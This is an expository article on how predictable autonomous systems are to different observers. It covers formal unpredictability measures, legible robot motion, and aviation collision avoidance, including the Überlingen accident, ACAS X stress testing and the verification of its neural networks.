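# Predictability of Autonomous Systems Among People: Cases from Air, Land, Sea and Cyberspace

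## What it means for a machine among people to be predictable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions for a period without a person directing each one. Such systems now drive cars, steer ships, guide aircraft away from one another, fire weapons, trade shares and carry out work on computer networks. Most of them operate in mixed environments, where autonomous systems, people and other machines act at once and respond to one another. The predictability of a system is how well a given observer, with given information and effort, can anticipate what it will do or what will result. The definition includes the observer because a passer-by may be unable to predict a machine that its maker can predict well.

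A driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing in light rain while a woman with a pushchair waits at the kerb. Three parties have to predict what the car will do. The certifier, who may be a regulator or a safety engineer at the company, had to judge months earlier whether cars with this software would stop at crossings in general. The certifier could spend weeks on test records and design documents, but could not know the conditions on this street on this evening. The operator, in a control room or in the driver's seat, watches the car and has to judge whether it will cope or needs help. The woman has perhaps two seconds and can judge only by the car's motion. A second driverless car coming the other way is in much the same position.

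They also need to know different things. The woman needs to know the car's next action, in this case whether it will brake now. The operator cares more about whether the trip will end safely, at whatever speed and by whatever route. Outcome prediction means forecasting whether a system's behaviour will be safe or correct, without forecasting each action. The certifier mostly works with an average over many uses. If 1% of trips end in a minor failure, and the failures are independent, then 10,000 trips will produce between about 80 and 120 failures 95% of the time, though nobody can say which trips will fail.

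That calculation does not hold when failures are not independent. In a correlated failure, many units fail in the same way at once because they share software, data or a dependency, and a fleet of identical cars shares all of these. The fourth thing to predict is therefore the behaviour of a whole population of systems. One car can leave a jammed road for a side street without doing harm, but a thousand cars with the same map and the same rule will jam the side street. Such behaviour, which does not show when one examines each system alone, is called emergent behaviour.

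Someone who can make one of these predictions may not be able to make the others. For example, if a traffic-light detector always outputs "green", anyone can predict its next output with certainty, but to predict whether that output will be correct, they have to do the detector's job and look at the light themselves.

### Predictable, reliable, understandable, deterministic

A system can be unreliable and still predictable. A car that refuses to start whenever the temperature drops below minus 20 degrees is unreliable in a cold winter, but its owner knows when it will fail and can plan around it. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) asked an international panel of experts from engineering, medicine, aerospace and defence what stood in the way of trusting autonomous systems, then defined the terms that came up. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*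 defines reliability as the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and distinguishes it from predictability, "as failing could be predictable". Safety engineers worry more about the opposite case, in which a system fails once in a million hours for reasons nobody has found. Such a system is highly reliable, but no one can anticipate its failures.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. It was written for the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, where predictability has become a legal demand. In Holland Michel's account, a predictable system does what people expect of it, and an understandable one does so for reasons that people can follow. A system can have either property without the other. A rider can predict a familiar horse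 without knowing how its nervous system works. A meteorologist understands the equations of the atmosphere but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel. An explanation comes after the failure, but the customer wanted somebody to foresee it. The paper also warns that language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give a human-sounding explanation of an answer that does not describe the actual cause of the answer.

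Determinism is a property of the machine alone, regardless of any observer. A deterministic system always behaves the same way from exactly the same starting state. It may still be unpredictable, because nobody can measure that state exactly. *Limits to prediction*, a Princeton University text on forecasting, describes the standard example of the weather, where arbitrarily small initial differences tend to grow over time. If an error in the measured position of an object doubles every second, one millimetre becomes about one metre in ten seconds. A sensor ten times as precise delays this by only a little over three seconds. Conversely, a random process can be predictable in aggregate, as with a fair die, whose average over ten thousand throws is easy to forecast.

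### A measure of unpredictability

Holland Michel's study ended with a call for standard metrics to grade predictability, one of the five recommendations that *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short summary of it, lists. Zhou and colleagues offer a candidate. They define the unpredictability Q of a system in its setting as the lowest expected score that any predictor of a given family and budget can reach:

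Q = min over f in F(b) of E[ S( f(H), v ) ]

In the formula, H is the history up to the moment of prediction, including the system, its user and the task at hand. The predictor f turns H into a probability for each possible outcome, and v is the outcome that occurs, for instance "arrived safely" or "did not". S is a scoring rule that turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a penalty, and E averages that penalty over all the situations the system encounters. The minimum selects the best predictor in F(b), the family of predictors someone could build within a budget b of data, computing power or measured features. A low Q means that the system is highly predictable.

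The scoring rule has to be proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. For an outcome that either happens (v = 1) or does not (v = 0), it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and v. Zhou and colleagues work through an event that happens with probability 0.7, like the toss of a biased coin. A perfect predictor states 0.7 every time, and its expected score is

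0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

When the true probability is 0.7, the lowest possible expected score is 0.21, which comes from a forecast of 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, and a forecast of certainty has 0.30. In general, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true probability and q is the stated one. The first term is the forecaster's error, which more data and better methods can reduce to zero. The second term comes from chance in the process itself, so better forecasting can't reduce it.

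The measure depends on both the system and the observer, because the minimum is taken over a family of predictors. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Burnell and other researchers on the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest in which programs navigate a simulated arena. The experiment compared different ways of forecasting whether a given program would succeed at a given test, using the same programs throughout. Always guessing the most common result gave a Brier score of 0.453, where lower is better. Predicting the overall success rate gave 0.248, and predicting each program's own success rate gave 0.176. A model given the program's identity and the reward's size, distance and position reached 0.154.

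A deterministic machine can also be hard to predict. Its Q is zero when the family of predictors includes every computable one, but finding the perfect predictor is intractable in practice. The woman at the kerb has a very small budget b, so the car's Q may be high for her while it is low for the certifier.

### Six cars with the same average

Zhou and colleagues then imagine six self-driving cars, labelled A to F, that drive on roads with varying windingness and fog. All have the same expected performance, 62.5%, so a buyer could not choose between them on the average alone. Car A does well on straight roads and badly on winding ones, so a simple function of windingness predicts its success well. Car B's success can be predicted from fog in the same way. Predicting the success of cars C and D requires both features. For E and F, no simple function of the two features has much predictive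 power, and there may be no pattern at all.

A forecaster who knows only the average states 0.625 for every trip. If each trip either succeeds or fails, the expected Brier score is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, for all six cars. In a simplified case where car A always succeeds below some degree of windingness and always fails above it, a forecaster who can see the road ahead scores zero. If no one can measure more than two features, the score for car F may never fall much below 0.23.

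Car A is therefore the more useful machine, despite its identical average, because its owner can keep it off winding roads. Zhou and colleagues call the set of conditions in which a system is predictably good its validity envelope. This is the largest part of the range of situations in which expected performance is at least some level ω and the predictor's expected penalty is at most some level σ. If an owner set ω at 0.99 and σ at 0.01, car A would have a large envelope of straight roads and car F might have none. A related, older engineering term, the operating domain, refers to the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which a system is meant to work. A maker declares an operating domain but needs evidence to establish a validity envelope, and a careful maker would keep the domain inside the envelope.

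In 2022, Zhou and other researchers trained a small predictor to guess when models of the GPT-3 family, an early generation of language models, would fail at tidying up data. Refusing the tasks to which the predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Among the remaining tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. The models' own confidence was a slightly better guide than the predictor, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest model (lower is better). But someone has to run a model to learn its confidence, which is much riskier when the model is driving a car on a mountain road than when it is tidying a spreadsheet.

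The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. The lesser one is that a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable and has a Q of zero, so Zhou and colleagues ask for high performance as well as low unpredictability. They do not dwell on the more serious one, which is that a penalty averaged over all trips barely reflects rare disasters, the events that matter most. If a car causes a serious crash on one trip in a million, a predictor that always states "no crash" has an expected Brier score of one in a million, which looks almost perfect, yet it anticipates none of the crashes. The certifier therefore needs to assess rare disasters separately or use a scoring rule that gives them more weight.

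### Motion that people expect and motion that shows its goal

The woman at the kerb has to judge what the car will do from its movement, and none of this mathematics helps her. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that reading a movement involves two opposite inferences. An observer who knows the robot is reaching for a cup expects its hand to go straight there, and motion that matches this expectation is predictable in their sense. Without knowing the goal, the observer has to infer it from the motion. If the hand veers right, the robot must be reaching for the cup on the right. Motion is legible when an observer can infer the correct goal from it quickly and confidently. The word comes from handwriting, and they compare predictable motion to a diary written in one's usual hand and legible motion to a note written more carefully for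 someone else.

Bayes' rule turns legibility into a number. After an observer has seen the first part of a path, the probability of each possible goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G).

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The other factor is the probability that a path to G would begin as the observed one did. To compute it, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect efficient motion. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and a probability proportional to exp(−C), which falls exponentially as the cost rises but never reaches zero. They also use exp(−C) to score predictability. The full calculation sums over every way the path could continue. If one keeps only the lowest-cost continuation, the result is exp(−detour), where the detour is the distance covered so far, plus the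 shortest distance from there to G, minus the shortest distance from the start to G.

A robot reaches for a green cup 40 centimetres in front of its hand and 5 to the right. A red cup is 40 centimetres in front and 5 to the left. Both cups are equally likely goals at the start, and each centimetre of path counts as one unit. If the hand goes straight for the green cup, it is only 1.25 centimetres right of centre after 10 centimetres of forward travel. The detour is zero for green and 0.41 for red, so the probability of green is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.41)), about 60%. This motion is perfectly predictable but barely legible. If the hand instead swings 5 centimetres to the right over the same forward distance, the detours are 0.87 for green and 2.49 for red, and the probability of green rises to 84%. However, the path's predictability score falls to exp(−0.87), or 42%, of the straight path's score.

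In tests with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration made motion significantly more legible, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the path became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The reasoning above does not account for this limit, since it implies that the robot should keep exaggerating and that a swing of 15 centimetres would bring the probability of green to 99%. Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy was a "trust region", a cap on how far the motion may stray from what people expect.

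The formula above allows only the goals on the observer's list. A person who watches a hand swing wildly to one side can also conclude that the list was wrong, and that the robot has another goal or has broken down. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) explains this by adding one more hypothesis, with a low prior probability, under which every motion is equally likely. If this hypothesis has a prior of 2% and assigns every motion a likelihood of 0.01, on a scale where the straight path to a goal scores 1, the example with the cups gives the following results.

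| Position after 10 cm of forward travel | Detour for green | Probability of green, two goals only | Probability of green, with "something else" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 cm to the right (straight path) | 0 cm | 60% | 60% |
| 5 cm to the right | 0.87 cm | 84% | 83% |
| 15 cm to the right | 9.34 cm | 99% | 18% |

The added hypothesis makes almost no difference to the first two paths. With the third, most of the probability (82%) moves to "something else", much as the novice users lost confidence. Sreedharan and colleagues use "explicable" for what Dragan and colleagues call "predictable", and keep "predictable" for motion whose beginning lets an observer guess the rest. They also note that an observer cannot tell from the motion alone whether it is leading to a true or false conclusion, so the techniques for legible motion would work equally well for deception.

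A self-driving car that brakes at the last comfortable moment before a crossing saves a second or two, but a pedestrian waiting there can't tell until then whether it will yield. If the car slows early and visibly, she knows sooner.

All of these formulas depend on what people expect, which the assumption of shortest paths approximates only crudely. Dragan and Srinivasa call it a key challenge to find the cost function that each observer has in mind. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose to estimate the expectations from data. They would ask people to demonstrate how they would move in a given situation, and fit a probability distribution to the demonstrations. The predictability of a robot's path is then its average log-probability per step under that distribution. Next they would let the robot act, record when people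 step in to stop or correct it, and multiply the probability of each path by the estimated chance that nobody intervenes. Suppose that 70% of people pass an oncoming person in a corridor on the left and 30% on the right, but that they interrupt a robot half of the time when it passes on the left and 10% of the time when it passes on the right. The products are 0.35 and 0.27, which rescale to probabilities of 56% for the left and 44% for the right. These differ from 70% and 30% because people don't want a robot to move exactly as they do.

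This proposal still needs testing. Pagliarani and colleagues call the estimates proxies that depend on the people sampled, the setting and the instructions, and they want the estimates checked against people's own reports of surprise. For machines in public places, the choice of people seems the most serious concern, because demonstrations by adult volunteers in a laboratory may not describe what a child or a cyclist expects from a car.

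### Whether full predictability is possible, or desirable

Zhou and colleagues concede that nobody can anticipate the full behaviour of many systems, and that nobody should want to. The 0.21 in the coin example already shows one limit. *Limits to prediction* adds another, the shocks that no one can measure beforehand, such as an accident. One reason not to want full predictability is that people build capable systems partly to get results that the users could not have produced. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, would have been a poor player if its makers could have predicted every move. Predictability can also be a security risk because, as Sreedharan and colleagues remark, someone who can anticipate a machine can plan around it or exploit it. A pedestrian who knows that a car will always give way can hold it up at will, and an enemy who can forecast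 a weapon's behaviour can evade it.

One approach is to predict a machine's outcomes instead of its actions. We can predict that AlphaGo will win without foreseeing its moves, and an estimate of the chance of arriving safely is useful to a passenger who doesn't know the route. Such predictions serve certifiers and most operators well, but they help bystanders much less. A pedestrian at a crossing needs to know whether this car will stop in the next two seconds, and she can't infer that from knowing that 99.99% of trips end safely. Her own step off the kerb also affects the outcome. People who share physical space with a machine need to be able to predict its next action a short time ahead, even if the plan behind it is surprising. We should therefore ask which observers need to predict what, and how far ahead, instead of aiming for full predictability.

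### Where unpredictability comes from

Some of the difficulty of predicting an autonomous system lies inside the machine. Many of these systems contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by an engineer. In *Part 1* of an essay on autonomous systems and safety, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2017) calls such a network opaque because no inspection of its structure will show why it makes a particular decision. Joshua Kroll disputes the general point in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that people can always understand software at a higher level, by its design and purpose and by its inputs and outcomes, and that its mechanisms remain open to examination. For prediction, Kroll's observation about inputs and outcomes matters more, because the outside predictors of the previous pages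 never look inside the system. But opacity still removes the most direct grounds for confidence about how the system will respond to inputs that no one has tried.

Those untried inputs are the second difficulty. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use, such as snow for a car that learned in Arizona, or a new camera with a different resolution. The shift also affects a predictor fitted to the old conditions, so the forecast may go wrong just when it matters. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a later study of data problems in military systems, concludes that autonomous systems will be liable to failures that are inevitable yet impossible to anticipate.

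Interaction makes prediction harder, because people and machines each adjust their behavior to what they expect the other to do. A driverless car predicts a pedestrian's path while she predicts the car's. They get stuck if both wait, and they collide if each goes ahead expecting the other to wait. Over months, pedestrians who have learned that driverless cars give way will step out sooner, so the cars will face behavior that their tests did not include.

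Software updates weaken earlier evidence in a different way. Winfield notes that safety certification assumes a system that never changes, so a system that keeps learning in use invalidates its certificate. An update from the manufacturer raises the same problem in a milder form. Ten million kilometres of good driving by last month's version are evidence about this month's version only to the extent that the two behave alike. Because the update reaches the whole fleet at once, a new fault in it can cause correlated failures from the first day.

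Finally, adversaries search for inputs that nobody foresaw. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a report on Holland Michel's second study, describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and an image-recognition program identified the apple as an iPod. A failure that would almost never occur by chance can become routine once someone benefits from causing it, so failure rates from peaceful use do not predict how often a system will fail against an adversary.

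Engineers and regulators have four main ways to anticipate a system's behaviour. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. It now extends to some neural networks, but the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate. Simulation runs the system through many artificial situations, often using a search procedure to find the ones in which it fails, but it can find only failures that the simulated world can produce. Operating statistics count what happens in real use. They include the effects of causes nobody thought of, but only after those effects have occurred, and they show rare events only if the system has been used enough. Restriction of use keeps the system inside an operating domain where its behaviour is well known, often with a run-time safeguard, a simpler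 mechanism that monitors the system and can override, limit or stop it.

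## Air: collision avoidance systems and the Überlingen accident

An airborne collision avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft may be about to collide with theirs and, if the danger persists, instructs them to climb or descend. Large airliners carry one called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS II works independently of them as a last resort. It selects the escape manoeuvre by itself within seconds, but the pilots have to fly it.

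The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the history of TCAS through a series of accidents in its booklet on version 7.1. The search for such a device began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 sped up the work and led Congress to make the equipment compulsory. The FAA's safety studies concluded that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, although it would also cause a few new ones. Those figures assume that pilots respond as the designers expect.

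### How TCAS II works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. About once a second, TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay of each reply gives the distance, the antenna gives a rough direction, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS II compares successive replies to calculate how fast the distance is shrinking. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

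The main quantity in the calculation is the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau:

τ = distance / closing speed

A threshold in seconds gives the crew the same warning time at any closing speed. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the threshold for an instruction to manoeuvre is 35 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile each second, so they are 35 × 0.25 = 8.75 nautical miles apart when τ reaches 35 seconds. At 300 knots, they would be 2.9 nautical miles apart. TCAS II also requires that the aircraft either be due to reach the same altitude within those 35 seconds or already be within 700 feet of each other vertically.

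The formula fails when two aircraft converge slowly. If one drifts towards the other at 20 knots, they will be less than 0.2 miles apart before τ falls to 35 seconds, and a small turn could then cause a collision. TCAS II therefore also applies a minimum distance of 1.1 miles at these altitudes.

The crew receives up to two kinds of alert. At 48 seconds, a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") helps the pilots find the other aircraft and prepares them for what may follow. According to FAA slides on the current system, they must not manoeuvre because of this advisory. At 35 seconds, a resolution advisory tells them what to do, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". Near the ground, the thresholds fall to 20 seconds or less, because longer warnings in crowded airspace would produce too many unnecessary alerts.

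To choose the advisory, the software projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and compares the separation that a climb and a descent would give. It chooses the manoeuvre that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude if that gives enough separation (600 feet at altitudes between 20,000 and 42,000 feet). It then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough separation.

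According to the FAA booklet, this comparison includes a prediction that the pilot will begin to respond within five seconds, accelerate vertically at 0.25 g, and reach 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who does this changes altitude by about 710 feet in 35 seconds. If two aircraft start at the same altitude and the crews respond in opposite directions, they end up about 1,420 feet apart. If one crew responds and the other flies level, they end up about 710 feet apart, which is still enough. If both go the same way at the same rate, the separation is zero, so manoeuvring against an advisory is much more dangerous than ignoring it.

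The two aircraft must choose opposite directions, which they coordinate by exchanging messages. When TCAS II on one aircraft selects a climb, it transmits a message every second that restricts the other aircraft's system to descent advisories. Usually one system detects the conflict slightly earlier, and the other selects the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This rule prevents the kind of standoff that can arise between a driverless car and a pedestrian.

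### The collision of 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), using the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

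Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for this part of German airspace. One controller was handling all of the centre's traffic while his colleague rested, a practice the management had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, with a separate screen and radio frequency. Technicians were working on the radar system that night, and he did not know that this prevented his screen from displaying its usual conflict warning. They had also switched off the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

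| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | "Descend, descend"; the crew obeys about two seconds later | "Climb, climb"; the crew has just begun to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | Acknowledges the controller and keeps descending | Repeats the instruction and reports other traffic on the wrong side |
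| 21:35:10 | "Increase descent" | Descending | |
| 21:35:19 | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Descending | Does not notice the report, because the Airbus is calling |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | "Increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The BFU puts the closing speed at 702 to 718 knots. At that speed, the aircraft would reach the 35-second threshold when they were about 6.9 miles apart. The resolution advisories came 35 seconds before the collision, as they should have. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duty on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". A few seconds later, the navigator said that the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

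Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that both TCAS computers had worked as designed. Their advisories were complementary and would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Testing TCAS or the control centre in isolation would not have revealed this interaction, which makes the accident a clear case of emergent behaviour.

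### Which predictions failed

The Boeing's pilots needed the Tupolev to climb or at least stay level. They had no direct evidence that it would, and at night, with the aircraft closing at more than 360 metres per second, they could not avoid it by sight. The message their system had received showed only which advisory the Tupolev's system had selected. TCAS II coordinates the advisories, but whether an aircraft follows its advisory depends on the crew.

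The Tupolev's crew seem to have thought about the Boeing as if it had no TCAS. According to the BFU, they decided to keep descending without considering that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite advisory at the same moment. The controller's information also misled them, since he placed the traffic at two o'clock, to their right, when the Boeing was at ten o'clock. Their operations manual didn't help them choose, because it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but also described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument.

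The controller expected the Boeing to remain at 36,000 feet. He saw the Tupolev begin to descend, believed he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus. His equipment did not show him TCAS advisories, so he could learn of the Boeing's descent only by radar or radio. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came, because the copilot had just left his seat, and then the frequency was busy. The crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the advisory, 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU doubts that the controller could have found a safe instruction in the remaining time even if he had noticed the report.

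### Changes to the rules and to the logic

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller instructs otherwise. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. ICAO's procedures now contain this rule. It makes crews safer partly by making them easier to predict, since a pilot who sees "Descend" can infer that the other crew is not descending. The BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way to send advisories automatically to controllers' screens.

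Engineers also changed the software. When another aircraft's manoeuvre defeats an advisory, TCAS II can issue a reversal, for example from "Descend" to "Climb". Both aircraft at Überlingen carried version 7.0, which could do this even when the other aircraft also had TCAS. But the FAA describes a weakness in what it calls a vertical chase, in which two aircraft at nearly the same altitude climb or descend together because one crew is following its advisory and the other is not. This had happened in a near-collision over Japan in 2001, and a proposed correction called CP 112 existed before Überlingen. When Eurocontrol simulated the accident with CP 112, TCAS issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

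The correction was slow to reach cockpits. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that a revised proposal, CP112E, came in 2004. The laboratory and an FAA technical centre then evaluated it in simulations designed to expose the limits of the logic. Version 7.1, with the new reversal logic, was approved as a US standard in June 2008, and the FAA expected the first units to be in operation in 2010 or 2011, eight or nine years after the accident. According to the page *TCAS II version 7.1*, this version is now compulsory in European airspace.

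### How often pilots follow the advisories

Pilots follow some types of advisory more often than others. The FAA reports that pilots did not follow most of the initial advisories that reversed their vertical direction, such as a "Climb" during a descent. Many of these came when two aircraft were approaching each other's altitude but were about to level off safely. In such encounters, Version 7.0 therefore first issues an advisory to limit vertical speed, which reinforces what the pilots probably intended, and strengthens the advisory only if they don't respond.

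A second problem was the wording of the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but monitoring in Europe found many cases in which pilots increased it, as *TCAS II version 7.1* describes. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Levelling off is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than the geometry requires, but the designers accepted this to make the instruction unambiguous. In both cases they made the system safer by fitting it to how pilots behave.

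A single compliance rate is a poor measure of the danger. If each crew followed 90% of advisories, independently of the other, both would comply in 81% of encounters and only one would comply in 18%. By the earlier calculation, most of that 18% would still end safely if the noncompliant crew flew level. The serious risk would come from encounters where that crew climbed or descended against its advisory. Safety analysts therefore need to count opposite responses separately from late or missing ones. They also can't assume that the two crews' errors are independent, because one mistaken instruction from a controller can affect how both crews respond.

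Conflicts between controllers and TCAS continued after the new rule. According to a news item posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 miles horizontally of each other near Bern in June 2011, and Swiss investigators partly blamed a crew that followed its TCAS advisory at first but then obeyed the controller. This is second-hand evidence of one incident, but the pattern closely resembles Überlingen's.

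### ACAS X and its table of costs

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand and adjusted them over decades. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) explains that this made the system difficult to adapt to new surveillance equipment and new kinds of aircraft. Variants of its successor, ACAS X, include ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft and ACAS sXu for small ones. Their designers specify what counts as a good outcome, and a computer works out when to alert.

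They describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and the current advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. A near-collision has a very large penalty and an alert a small one, since unnecessary alerts distract crews. The sensors don't measure the state exactly, so the process is partially observable and the system has to work with estimates.

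The expected total cost of action a in state s is

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum selects the best action a′ there. A computer can solve this before any flight by starting at the end of the encounter, where the costs are known, and working backwards. The results fill a large table with a number for each state and action. In flight, the system looks up its estimated state and issues the advisory with the lowest number.

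Suppose, using invented figures, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 5 to an alert. In one state, the chance of a near-collision is 0.1% without an alert and 0.01% with one. The expected penalty is then 10 for staying silent and 5 + 1 = 6 for alerting, so the system alerts. When the aircraft are farther apart and the chances are 0.04% and 0.004%, the expected penalties are 4 for staying silent and 5.4 for alerting, so it waits. The penalties and probabilities determine when the system alerts, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

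This design can account for pilots' behaviour, since the probabilities may include the chance that a pilot responds late or not at all. Its drawback is that engineers cannot check the system by reading its rules. The table has a definite answer for every entry, but someone still has to check whether the answers are good.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A simple check is to simulate random encounters and count the near-collisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier test of 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a system failed in one encounter in a million, such a test would have a 22% chance of finding no failures. It would also use nearly all its computing time on uneventful flights.

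Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for failures instead. They worked on the team that validated ACAS X, and the FAA gave them prototypes while it was developing the system. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward, to find the most likely way for such a near-collision to happen.

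In the set-up that *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, the simulator's models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots all include chance. The search program controls that chance by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generators. It receives an infinite penalty for a run that ends without a near-collision. Otherwise its reward is the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failure scores highest. For example, a near-collision that needs three independent errors, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of one in a million and scores −13.8. Another that needs a single error with a probability of one in 10,000 scores −9.2, so the search would favour it.

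Lee and colleagues applied this method to encounters between two and three aircraft. They also ran a differential version that compared ACAS X with TCAS, which is useful because a replacement may be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old system handled. They gave the near-collisions they found to the developers, who could use them to improve the prototypes and assess the remaining risk. The method helps engineers find what to fix, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a system is safe, and the ranking of failures depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the simulator. If simulated pilots never follow a controller's instruction over an advisory, the search can't find an accident like Überlingen.

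### Proving properties of the table and the networks

In 2015, Jeannin and other researchers applied formal verification to ACAS X using a hybrid-systems model, which combines the continuous motion of aircraft with the discrete changes between advisories. According to Katz and colleagues, the researchers analysed a table-based controller and looked for input regions in which collisions cannot occur.

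As a simplified example of such a region, suppose that another aircraft is flying level at the same altitude and that our pilot responds to "Climb" as the designers of TCAS II assumed. Climbing 100 feet takes about 10.5 seconds, including the five seconds before the pilot responds. A climb advisory therefore prevents a near-collision if it comes more than 10.5 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, which can be proved by algebra for infinitely many positions and speeds at once. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, the climb takes 15.5 seconds. If the other aircraft climbs at the same rate, there is no safe region.

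The ACAS Xu table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The version that Katz and colleagues examined has 45 networks, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

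A network can produce an output for any input between the points of the original table, so testing it at those points doesn't rule out errors in between. Each network contains 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Knowing which nodes are at zero would reduce the network to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called simplex could then determine whether any input in a given range violates a property. But 300 nodes allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and zero nodes, and Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

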